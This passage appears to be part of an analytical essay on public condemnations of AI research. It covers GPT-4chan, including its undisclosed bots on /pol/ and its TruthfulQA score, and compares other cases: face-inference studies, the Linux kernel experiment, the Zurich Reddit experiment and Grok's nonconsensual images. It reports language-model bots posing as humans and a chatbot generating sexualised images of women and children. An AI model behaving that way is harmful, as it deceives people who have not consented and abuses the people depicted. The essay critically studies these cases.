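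By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Joelle Pineau, a managing director at Meta AI; Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the language model company Cohere; Raia Hadsell, a senior director of research at DeepMind; and Miles Brundage, head of policy research at OpenAI. About ten signers gave DeepMind as their employer and three gave OpenAI. Many doctoral students, some undergraduates and a schoolteacher also signed. Most signers worked in machine learning or close to it, whereas the 2020 letter had drawn heavily on sociologists, historians and lawyers. The 2022 statement is therefore better evidence of what people inside the field thought, or at least of what they were willing to say publicly about a man after the site hosting his model had decided against him.

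Signing the statement also required no sacrifice from staff at established laboratories, which had no plans to release disguised racist bots on a message board.

### The TruthfulQA score

Kilcher claimed that his model was more truthful than GPT-3 and GPT-J, and Delangue gave the score behind this claim as one reason for keeping the model online. The score came from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tests models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3 wrongly answered that you may develop arthritis. A model that imitates text from the web also learns popular errors, and larger models, which imitate better, mostly did worse on the test.

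In the multiple-choice version that Kilcher emphasised, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, usually four or five per question, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing would get 22.6 percent right, and GPT-4chan got 22.5 percent, as one of the test's designers pointed out. The difference is about one correct answer on 817 questions.

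GPT-3 and GPT-J did worse than guessing because they had learned common misconceptions and chose them over true answers. Kurenkov's explanation for GPT-4chan's small lead, that fine-tuning had made its answers more random, fits these numbers well. On his account, fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised the score even more. GPT-Neo, a model about one-fiftieth the size of GPT-J, had already scored 26 percent without anyone claiming that it was an advance in honesty.

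GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues had tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model and thrown away those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more with that experience in mind. A different model could beat GPT-3 on such questions simply by making different mistakes.

GPT-4chan also scored higher when it had to write its own answers. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues rated informativeness separately for this reason. Kurenkov noted that a model trained on 4chan could do well by writing something irrelevant. He also doubted that the grader, a version of GPT-3 trained on more conventional text, could reliably judge 4chan prose.

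It is less clear what Kilcher meant by the claim. In the video he said that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model", which sounds like a joke at the expense of the test. Vee took it that way and considered it a legitimate contribution to research, because a test has a problem if a hate speech generator beats respectable models on it. Mellor also reports that Kilcher admitted the result might come from the test's shortcomings. Kurenkov had found no sign of that interpretation in what Kilcher published. In the documentation, Kilcher wrote seriously that GPT-4chan "does significantly outperform" the other two models, and he used the score on Twitter to answer the charge that he had designed a harmful model.

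Vee's reading of the video seems right, though the flaw was modest. The test did detect that GPT-3 repeats misconceptions, but like any multiple-choice test, it could not show that a model scoring at chance knows anything. When its designers replaced the multiple-choice version in 2025, they gave a different reason in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. They found that older results were probably still valid.

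Delangue had read the score much as Vee did. He wrote that by outperforming GPT-J and GPT-3 the model had brought "interesting insights into the limitations of existing benchmarks", and gave this as one reason for keeping it online. Oakden-Rayner and Cramer argued, according to Vee, that Kilcher could have made his point about the test without releasing the model.

### Kilcher's defence and the replies to it

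Kilcher kept asking his critics for one concrete instance of harm. He told Vice that they offered "vague grandstanding statements" and "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was obviously foreseeable and that nobody should have to wait for it to happen. On Twitter, Jonathan Mannhart compared Kilcher to a polluter who demands to see a particular case of lung cancer. The comparison is apt because a little more abuse on a website would have small, untraceable effects on many readers. But it only explains why evidence of harm would be missing. Kilcher was right that nobody had documented an injury, but the readers were anonymous and his critics had had only a few days, so the lack of documented harm is very weak evidence either way.

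He also argued that anyone could do the same damage with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words. He said the hard part was writing the bots, and he had not shared that code. This is a good argument about skilled programmers, who could have built their own GPT-4chan because the dataset, the original model and the instructions were all public. Kurenkov was more worried about people who could program but knew nothing about AI, for whom Kilcher had done the difficult steps. Cramer tried the model with four harmless posts from her Twitter feed. It answered one with a racial slur and expanded another, about climate change, into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

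Arthur Holland Michel, who writes for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was struck that one man had produced 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher answered that GPT-4chan was "very unsuitable for running targeted anything", because it tended to misbehave in odd ways. That would limit its use against a chosen victim, but it wouldn't stop someone from using it to make a forum unreadable.

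The argument from swear words is also hard to reconcile with Kilcher's case for the model's research value. The model was interesting because, unlike a list of swear words, it could pass for a /pol/ user, at least for a while.

His third defence was that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), he said the bots had no effect on users beyond making them wonder about the stranger from the Seychelles. Roman Ring, a DeepMind engineer who later signed the statement, thought the bots had amplified the board's opinions and might conceivably have pushed somebody over the edge. Oakden-Rayner objected that many teenagers read 4chan and that such sites are known to radicalise people. Kilcher has a point about offence, since people choose to visit /pol/, but his argument doesn't cover the deception. Users had chosen to read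 vile posts by other people, and may well have thought they were learning what other people believed.

Kilcher added that he was "a YouTuber" and not an academic, which would put him outside the rules for experiments on human subjects. Formally, the rules didn't apply to him, because he worked outside any university and no ethics board had authority over him. But messages that Kurenkov read on Kilcher's Discord server show that Kilcher had at first hoped to write a paper about the experiment as a kind of Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person, though he later dropped the idea. It would be odd for the need for subjects' consent to depend on whether the experimenter intended to publish.

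After Kilcher and Oakden-Rayner argued on Twitter, strangers sent Oakden-Rayner transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. On 9 June Oakden-Rayner posted a summary of the messages for anyone wondering what happens to people who speak out against unethical behaviour in AI. Her experience suggests that signing a joint statement is safer than criticising alone, because abusive people find it harder to single out one critic from a list of 360. This statement appeared almost two weeks too late to protect her.

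### Whether the signers singled out one man

Some researchers who disapproved of Kilcher's actions also objected to the statement. Dustin Tran, a senior research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the model's unrestricted deployment but said that a letter against "a single independent researcher" smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. He thought there must be more civil and actionable approaches.

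Liang and Reich argue in the statement that a field without written rules can at least agree about flagrant cases. Such cases usually involve an identifiable person, and here that person was well known. Kilcher was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, his videos had a large following, and about 143,000 people had watched this one by the time Kurenkov wrote about it. Kurenkov, who signed the statement, had praised Kilcher's other videos in his article and said he hoped it would not bring further criticism on him. Liang and Reich were less careful. After condemning the deployment, they added that Kilcher himself "undermines the responsible practice of AI science".

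Vee raised a broader version of Tran's complaint. She described the signers as a few hundred credentialed researchers, mostly from places like Stanford and Microsoft, writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who use free tools at home. She doubted that the two groups form a single "AI community" with shared rules. She also asked whether others should share the blame, including the researchers who collected the 4chan posts and the companies behind the models and the hosting. One of those researchers, Antonis Papasavva, lead author on *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, had signed the statement.

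Papasavva could sign the statement without contradicting himself because it was narrowly worded. He had published data for research, while Kilcher had deployed a model on people who didn't know about it. If Liang and Reich had condemned releasing anything that makes hate speech easier to automate, they would have had to explain why Papasavva's dataset, which anyone could still download, was different.

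Tran's point about being actionable is harder to answer. By 21 June the bots were off, the model was gone from Hugging Face and Kilcher had expressed some regret. The rules for the next model still had to be settled, but the signers, some of whom helped run the laboratories that would build it, made no proposals or promises about their own conduct.

### What changed afterwards

The clearest change after the outcry was Hugging Face's introduction of gated access to models. The company was already developing the feature and would probably have released it anyway, but the outcry determined when it appeared. Hugging Face kept gating as an option for high-risk models. The outcry may also have contributed to the company's fuller content rules of August 2022 and June 2023.

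While deciding what to do about GPT-4chan, Hugging Face staff said their approach would be relevant to all models, though they later called the situation rather unique. They did not go on to ban models trained on 4chan in general. Years later, another user announced new models trained on other 4chan boards in *GPT4chan Series Release*, a post on Hugging Face.

The statement had less visible effect. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, an appeal published by two Stanford centres a month earlier, had called for common rules before the scandal. No later release standard seems to rely on the statement, and companies continued to decide for themselves what to release.

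Kilcher's limited change of mind also came too early for the statement to have caused it. On 7 June he tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, a reference to the prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley song. A day later The Verge quoted him as saying that, if he had to criticise himself, he would mostly criticise the decision to start the project. He planned to spend his time on things with a "much more positive community-outcome".

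Kilcher's later activity is better evidence than either remark. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built a free chat assistant, and links to a research paper from April 2023. Other researchers were evidently still willing to work with him. He had also not become solemn. In August 2022, two months after his peers declared that his actions deserved censure, he updated a model on the same site named "totally-harmless-model".

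## What a comparison of successful and failed condemnations shows

Springer never printed the Harrisburg paper, and Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan indefinitely. Because both condemnations succeeded, these two cases alone cannot show which of their features mattered. Eight other disputes include some failures for comparison. Six concern a particular paper, experiment or product, and two are boycotts of institutions. Few of them exactly fit the definition of a public condemnation. Some of the objectors were advocacy groups, forum moderators or, in one case, a single persistent professor, so the comparison also gives some idea of what critics achieve without many signatories.

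### Three studies of faces

In September 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University drew wide attention with software that predicted from dating-site photographs whether people were gay. Given photographs of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was gay 81 percent of the time, and 71 percent for women, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. Human judges scored 61 and 54 percent. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two large American gay rights organisations, called the study "junk science" and urged Stanford and the news media to expose it, in a press release quoted by Towleroad. The American Psychological Association, whose journal was about to publish the paper, made an extra check of the documents behind Stanford's ethics approval. It cleared the paper that month and later published it.

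Mahdi Hashemi and Margaret Hall published *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* in 2020 in the *Journal of Big Data*, which belongs to Springer Nature, the company that turned down the Harrisburg paper. Bowyer and colleagues copied the study's design for their critique. The only reason Hashemi and Hall gave for withdrawing the study in their *Retraction Note* (2020) was that they had not sought their ethics committee's approval before using human biometric data. They did not mention the photographs or the meaning of the label "criminal", so a reader of the note could conclude that the study would have been acceptable with that approval.

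Since 2019, Wiley has resisted requests to retract a paper on recognising Uyghur faces. The paper, by four professors in China and one in Australia, appeared in a Wiley journal in August 2018. The professors photographed 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at a Chinese university to find which parts of the face best separated the groups. Coda Story reports that few people noticed the paper until May 2019, when Os Keyes, who later criticised Kilcher, tweeted the abstract. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, Chinese police already used software that alerts them when a camera films someone who looks Uyghur. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing Wiley for a retraction. In November 2019, Wiley told critics that the paper was about a technology and not its applications, and that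 the field gained from studying people who were not white.

Wiley issued an expression of concern in September 2020. A year later Curtin University in Perth, where the Australian author had worked, concluded that he had obtained neither informed consent nor the necessary ethics approval. *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* (Belot, 2021) reported that Curtin had repeatedly urged Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley responded in January 2022 with a note under the paper's own title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), which removed Curtin's name from the paper and pointed out that the authors did have approval from the Chinese university. Wiley had still not retracted the paper in March 2024, when the journal issued a *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024).

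### Two experiments on people who had not agreed

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether an attacker could slip security flaws into free software by sending its maintainers small, helpful-looking corrections. In August 2020 they tried it on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without telling the people who would review the corrections. The reviewers accepted none of the three flawed corrections. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the resulting paper. Its referees had ranked the paper in the top 5 percent of submissions, according to a statement by the programme committee (IEEE S&P, 2021). After Wu and Lu tweeted their abstract in November, four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, wrote *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter asking the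 committee to reconsider "at once". The organisers sent Wu and Lu to their university's ethics board, which ruled that the work did not involve human subjects, and the paper remained accepted.

In April 2021 the same research group sent the kernel's developers some poor corrections from a different project, this time in good faith. A senior developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, proposed reviewing and purging every contribution from University of Minnesota addresses, according to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*. The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, sent the university its demands on 23 April, and the researchers apologised the next day in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They had withdrawn the paper by 29 April, according to Corbet's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021).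 The conference chairs had been planning a vote on whether to retract it.

The Zurich experiment resembled Kilcher's, but academics ran it. For several months, researchers used language models to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They didn't disclose that the accounts were automated, and some accounts posed as a rape victim or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators complained to the University of Zurich. Its ethics commission said that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that it could not block publication. It added that doing so would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. The moderators went public on 26 April 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).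 Two days later, Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands". The university then said that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### A chatbot, a university and a journal

In January 2026, users were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. One analysis counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). On 14 January, 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, the social network that includes Grok, from their app stores. Their letter to Apple, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026), cited Apple's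 rules for apps. Three American senators made the same request of both companies. Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok, but neither company seems to have removed either app. xAI did restrict the feature, and a group of attorneys general wrote that month that its limited measures appeared to have reduced the number of images, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

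The two boycotts date from the spring of 2018. KAIST, a South Korean technology university, had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. More than fifty AI researchers announced they would not work with anyone at KAIST until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He did so almost immediately, adding that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

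The pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence* received more than 3,000 signatures. Its organisers objected to a subscription journal in a field whose researchers mostly publish papers that anyone can read for free. Springer Nature launched the journal anyway in January 2019.

| Target | Who objected | Grounds | Gatekeeper | Did it act before or after the formal letter? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
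| Harrisburg paper, 2020 | Critics online, then over 2,400 signers | Biased records, physiognomy | Springer | Before, if its dates are right | Springer rejected the paper |
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Critics online, then 360 signers | Disguised bots, hate speech | Hugging Face | Before | Hugging Face blocked downloads |
| Sexual orientation study, 2017 | Two gay rights groups | Bad science, danger to gay people | American Psychological Association | After, with an extra ethics check | The association published it |
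| Hashemi and Hall's study, 2020 | Individual scientists | Flawed method; the stated ground was missing ethics approval | *Journal of Big Data* | No known letter against this paper alone | The authors agreed to a retraction |
| Uyghur faces paper, 2018 | Moreau, later Curtin University | Use in repression, lack of consent | Wiley | After, with an expression of concern and a note | Still not retracted in March 2024 |
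| Linux paper, 2020–21 | Four specialists, then Linux developers | Lack of consent, risk to software | IEEE symposium | After; it kept the paper, then planned a vote | The authors withdrew it |
| Reddit experiment, 2025 | Forum moderators, then Reddit | Deception, lack of consent | University of Zurich | After the complaint, with a warning only | The authors chose not to publish |
| Grok, 2026 | 28 groups, three senators | Sexual images without consent | Apple and Google | Apple reportedly threatened removal; timing unclear | No known removal; xAI limited the feature |
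| KAIST, 2018 | Over 50 AI researchers | Autonomous weapons | KAIST's president | After | He gave the promise they asked for |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2018 | Over 3,000 researchers | Subscription fees | Springer Nature | It did not act | The journal launched |

### How much ten cases can support

Seven features might explain why some of these objections worked: a gatekeeper that could easily act, a specific demand, a broken rule, bad science alongside the moral wrong, weak commercial interests, many or eminent signers, and press attention. If each is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, but the table has only ten rows. The features also tend to occur together. The Harrisburg paper, for example, had a publisher that had not committed itself, looked scientifically worthless, had not yet earned anyone money, and received wide press coverage. That case alone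 can't show which of these facts mattered.

Famous cases are also over-represented. An editor who drops a paper after a private email leaves no public record, and neither does a petition that gets forty signatures and no reply. The missing cases include both successes and failures, so it is hard to guess whether they would raise or lower the success rate.

Comparisons that hold a good deal constant deserve more weight than a tally of cases. The Linux paper stayed the same between November 2020, when the conference kept it, and April 2021, when its authors withdrew it, so the paper's faults cannot explain the difference. Moreau and Curtin pressed two publishers over studies that used the same collection of student photographs, and the publishers responded differently.

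### Cheap action and specific demands

Blocking one free model took Hugging Face little effort, and Springer only had to turn down a paper that it says it never accepted. Retracting the Uyghur paper would hardly have cost Wiley any money either, yet Wiley resisted for years. Other consequences may matter more than money, since a publisher that retracts a paper has to give the authors a reason and implicitly admits that its reviewers should have caught the problem.

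This would explain why acceptance seems to matter more than publication. Like Springer, the psychological association and the IEEE symposium had not yet printed the papers that people complained about, but they had accepted them, and both initially stood by their decision. Hugging Face is an exception, since it reversed its decision on GPT-4chan within about a day, but its broad terms of service meant it didn't have to prove anything against Kilcher first.

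The University of Zurich lacked authority over the experiment. The lead researcher had left the university in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university argued that the researchers were therefore responsible for the project and its publication. If so, the moderators had appealed to a body that could do little more than disapprove, as they had.

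The KAIST letter is the best evidence for making a specific demand. The researchers told one named person exactly what statement they wanted, and he made it. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign addressed Stanford and the press, although the psychological association controlled the paper's publication. They asked for the study to be "exposed", which an editor cannot do.

A clear request makes it easier to tell whether the gatekeeper has complied, but it gives the gatekeeper no new reason to comply. The four critics of the Linux paper asked the right people for a definite action and failed, as did Curtin and, apparently, the 28 groups that wrote to Apple and Google. The people who signed the statement on GPT-4chan asked for nothing, and the model was already gone. KAIST's president probably agreed so fast because the promise didn't require him to change any plans if, as he said, the university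 had never planned such weapons.

### Broken rules

Critics thought that the two American studies claiming to read hidden traits from faces were both dangerous and badly reasoned, but ethics approval decided what happened to them. Wang and Kosinski had approval, and their paper went ahead after the American Psychological Association checked the approval. The journal retracted Hashemi and Hall's paper because they had none.

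Editors have obvious reasons to prefer such grounds. They can check whether a consent form exists without settling what a face reveals, and fewer people will dispute that consent is needed. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 480 researchers who worked on face recognition and related subjects, about 15 percent thought that nobody should study sensitive characteristics such as sexual identity or ethnicity from faces, while over 40 percent thought that such studies require informed consent, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*.

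A complaint about consent does not always lead to a retraction. The IEEE, the engineers' association that runs the security symposium, retracted another study based on the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean photographs because its authors had deleted the database and would not say whether they had obtained consent. Wiley kept its paper and could cite an approval letter from the Chinese university, although IPVM found that the letter was dated two months after the authors had submitted the paper. The consent form was undated and unsigned, and did not tell the students that researchers would use their faces to identify ethnic groups. Wiley's expression of concern instead addressed whether the authors had taken the photographs in 2014, as they said, or several years earlier.

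Moreau had more success with *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, another Wiley journal, which had published studies of the DNA of Tibetans and other Chinese minorities. He raised his concerns in March 2021. In February 2024 the journal retracted the papers, and in at least one case it explained that the consent documents did not match the research, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Retraction took almost three years, even with consistent rules and a complaint that fitted them.

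Grok is the clearest case against relying on rules, which help critics when the gatekeeper regularly enforces them. Sexual images made without consent break Apple's rules, and those showing children are also criminal. The senators and advocacy groups could cite both the rules and the law, but they did not get the apps removed. In April 2026, the watchdog Tech Transparency Project reported that searching Apple's and Google's stores for words like "undress" still turned up apps for making such images (Bloomberg, *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them*, 2026).

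The Zurich researchers also broke rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, and they did neither. But the advice was not binding, so they didn't lose the right to publish by ignoring it.

### Bad science alongside a moral wrong

Critics of the Harrisburg paper could call it both worthless and harmful, and an editor can reject worthless work without a policy on harm. Opponents of the Linux paper gained a similar argument late in the dispute, when committee members examined the corrections themselves and concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. By then the committee also had serious ethical objections, so it is unclear how much the technical ones added.

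GPT-4chan counts against this explanation because it did what Kilcher said it did, and it would have been less of a problem if it had been worse at imitating 4chan. He was probably wrong about what its truthfulness score meant, but Hugging Face blocked the model because people could use it to hurt others.

Alleging bad science can also backfire, as it did with Wang and Kosinski, who suggested that their software had picked up effects of hormones in the womb. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that glasses, make-up, beards and camera angle could explain the result. They asked people about their appearance and habits, and found that eight yes-or-no questions distinguished lesbians from straight women about as well as the software did from a single picture.

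*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) tested the claim on 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. Leuner's neural network predicted sexual orientation with 68 percent accuracy for men and 77 percent for women, where guessing would score 50. A model trained on pictures blurred until little more than the main colours remained still scored 63 and 72 percent, so most of the accuracy evidently did not depend on facial structure. Leuner's results do not support every part of the critics' account, though. He found no link between head angle and sexual orientation, and changing a person's glasses, make-up or facial hair did not change the models' predictions.

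The software could do better than chance, but the biological explanation looks weak. "Junk science" fairly describes the explanation at most, and the paper's title and main claim were about accuracy. Kosinski and Wang have since listed Leuner's thesis in their *Author Note* as one of two successful replications. When an organisation condemns a study as false, the researchers can win the argument by showing that it is true, even if the original worry was about what governments would do with it.

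### Money, signatures and headlines

Weak commercial interests seem to make removal possible, but not likely. Nobody was selling the Harrisburg software or charging for GPT-4chan, and both lost their outlets quickly. Apple and Google had reasons to hesitate before removing Grok and X, because the apps belonged to one of the world's richest men and app stores take a cut of subscription payments. But Apple and Google also tolerated small, obscure "undressing" apps that can't have been important to their revenue, so lax enforcement may explain as much as commercial interest does. Wiley also kept an article on ethnic faces online, though it earned next to nothing from doing so.

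The number of signatures had almost no relation to the outcome. More than 3,000 people signed the pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence* and did not stop the journal, while just over fifty signatories got what they wanted from KAIST. The four-signature letter about the Linux paper failed, which is some evidence that numbers matter, but additional signatures were not the reason the authors withdrew the paper five months later. Moreau, who mostly acted alone, has contributed to more retractions than any of the petitioners. Rank is no better a guide, since the three senators also failed.

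The objectors' own power to withhold something looks more important. Kernel developers could refuse the University of Minnesota's code, and a research group that had worked on Linux security for five years could not easily do without their cooperation. Reddit could sue. The researchers who boycotted KAIST could withhold their time and reputations, which a university that wants foreign partners needs. In all three cases, the people under pressure gave way within days. The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence* used the same method but failed, probably because a journal needs only a small share of the field's papers and could get them from the many researchers who had not signed.

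The evidence that press attention helps condemnations succeed is mixed. The Linux and Reddit papers both survived a quiet complaint, then were abandoned within about a week of becoming notorious. But in both cases the publicity arrived together with sanctions or legal threats from an organisation the researchers had used as a test subject, so either could have been the cause. Publicity alone did little to Wang and Kosinski, whose study *The Economist* had featured on its cover. The Uyghur paper was still in the journal's archive in 2024, despite a national television investigation in Australia. Every dispute in the table made the news, so the comparison shows little about how critics fare without press coverage.

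### Procedures changed more readily than papers disappeared

The Linux affair had the most traceable effect on rules. In its statement of May 2021, the programme committee admitted that one reviewer had raised an ethical concern and that nobody had followed it up. It announced a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of technical merit, and a box on the review form for flagging concerns. It took the idea from a machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) also connects the affair with the ethics committees that leading security conferences have since set up. The evidence of an effect is far better here than for either of the main cases, because the institution itself named the paper that prompted the changes, announced them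 in writing and then made them.

Curtin adopted new guidelines for research that its staff do informally, without a contract. The Zurich ethics committee said that it would review projects more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them. Both institutions could change their own procedures without anyone's permission, but neither could get the work itself undone. Wiley refused Curtin's request, and Zurich said it lacked the power.

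All these reforms concern how researchers obtain approval and consent, and none bans a research topic. A researcher with willing volunteers and a signed approval could satisfy all of them and still try to predict ethnicity or criminality from faces. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024 and found that authors who discussed ethics mostly reported board approval, protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure of security flaws. They seldom weighed harms against benefits. The reforms offer very little to the organisers of the 2020 letter, who wanted a whole line of research to end. They come closer to what Liang and Reich wanted in 2022, because consent rules forbid deceiving strangers, but they would not have bound Kilcher.

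### Why the letter tends to come after the decision

In both main cases the gatekeeper seems to have decided before the signed letter appeared, and the other cases suggest a pattern. The Linux and Reddit papers were dropped by their own authors without any mass letter from researchers. Hashemi and Hall may have retracted their paper after the 2020 letter, which covered studies like theirs, but they gave an unrelated reason. KAIST's president is the only gatekeeper in the table who clearly did what a large group of researchers had asked in a signed letter, and he did it by making a promise, without having to close anything.

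The simplest explanation is that people can send angry messages faster than they can organize a letter. If the messages are going to get a paper or model removed, they will usually do so before the letter is ready. Letters and removals would then occur together even if no letter had ever caused a removal, because the same outrage leads to both.

Gatekeepers that had refused at first rarely changed their minds because more people asked, since a late letter that only repeats an objection with more signatures gives an editor no new reason to reconsider. The Linux committee reopened its decision after a public row, then found that the authors had not told their ethics board enough about the experiment. This new information undermined the board's ruling, on which the committee had relied. Critics of the Uyghur paper also presented new findings, about consent, which got them at least a note.

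A letter could still have an effect before it is published. Dryer publicly called for the 2020 letter weeks before Springer's editor reached a decision, and an editor who heard it was coming might have rejected the paper partly to avoid being its target. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, but it would also fit Springer's account, in which the rejection came before the letter.

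## Whether condemned research and models went on being made and used

The organisers of the 2020 letter cared less about three authors in Pennsylvania than about everyone else who might try to predict criminality from a face. Nobody can observe the work that such people gave up, but later papers, datasets and models can at least be traced.

### Inference from faces after June 2020

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, described a "recent surge" of studies that claim to predict hidden traits from faces or other records of appearance, and cited sixteen. Seven are dated 2021 or later. Six are dated 2020, and some of those may have come out before the letter, since the reference list gives only years.

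One of the 2020 studies, which Kabir and colleagues presented at an IEEE conference on "smart communities", most closely resembles the Harrisburg paper. They trained a neural network on pictures from the web to sort people into four groups (normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal) and reported 89.5 percent accuracy, but did not explain how they had assigned people to the groups. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense* reports that the sample pictures of "normal" people were studio photographs of models, while those of drug addicts were police mugshots, including one of Tiger Woods. Bowyer and colleagues had found the same flaw in earlier work.

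In 2023 Tsuchiya, Hatano and Nishiyama published a paper in *Artificial Life and Robotics* on a lie detector for remote job interviews. Participants gave false descriptions of pictures while a camera and sensors recorded their faces, pulse and eye movements. The classifier scored well, but with only four participants, it may have learned their individual habits.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang reported in *American Psychologist* in 2024 that software could predict political orientation from expressionless faces. Critics had attributed Wang and Kosinski's earlier result on sexual orientation to self-presentation, and this time the researchers controlled for it and for demographics. They seem to have improved their method in response to the criticism without changing their subject. The American Psychological Association published both papers, so the outcry over the first did not stop it from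 publishing their later work.

None of the seven later studies seems to be about predicting criminality from still photographs. The only studies Andrews and colleagues describe on that subject are Wu and Zhang's from 2016 and Hashemi and Hall's, which was retracted. The letter may have made that one claim unattractive while work on autism, politics and lying continued. But Andrews and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a genre and say that their list is not comprehensive, so they may have left out later papers on criminality. The list can't serve as a count, partly because it also includes at least one study that makes no claim about character. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022) concerns the impressions that faces make on other people, and one of its authors is Todorov, who had helped write the critique of Wang and Kosinski. A second list, which Sublime compiled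 in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), can't serve as a count either, because it puts papers that use these methods in the same table as reviews and critiques of them.

The number of papers may also matter less than it did in 2020, when someone had to train a special model to judge people by their faces. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a study in which general chatbots judged from facial features how trustworthy or competent people were, and how likely they were to commit crimes.

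### Personality from LinkedIn photographs

The most prominent recent work of this kind comes from professors of finance. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) collected photographs of about 96,000 people with MBA degrees, mostly from LinkedIn, and used software to estimate each person's "Big 5" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The software is an updated version of the one in a 2020 study by Kachur and colleagues, one of the sixteen studies that Andrews and colleagues cited as physiognomy.

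Guenzel and colleagues then compared the estimated traits with careers. Men in the top fifth for "desirable" personality had first salaries 8.4 percent higher than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8 percent. After they allowed for race, age, attractiveness, business school and photograph features such as smiling, the gap shrank to 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women.

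These numbers measure personality only indirectly. In Kachur and colleagues' own tests, the software's scores correlated with people's questionnaire answers at between 0.14 and 0.36. Squaring those figures shows that the photograph accounts for between 2 and 13 percent of the variation in the answers. None of the MBA graduates took a personality test to check the software, as Gizmodo's *We’re Doing AI Phrenology Again* pointed out. The salaries are also estimates, which a data company calculated from facts such as employer, position and location. A LinkedIn photograph may well predict a career slightly because people heading for consulting or banking choose a certain kind of picture, even if facial features reveal nothing about conscientiousness.

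The reception was mixed. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a writer at the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported having read the paper and "was impressed". Gizmodo called it debunked race science with AI added. *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, presented the study to a general audience while granting that the connection "may seem far-fetched". Two of the researchers work at Wharton, which funded the research. By November 2025 *The Economist* had run a column on whether facial analysis should help companies choose whom to hire. *Strategic CSR Privacy* (Chandler, 2026) shared that column with readers of a newsletter for business teachers. The team had presented the research at more than a dozen universities and conferences, and in 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper.

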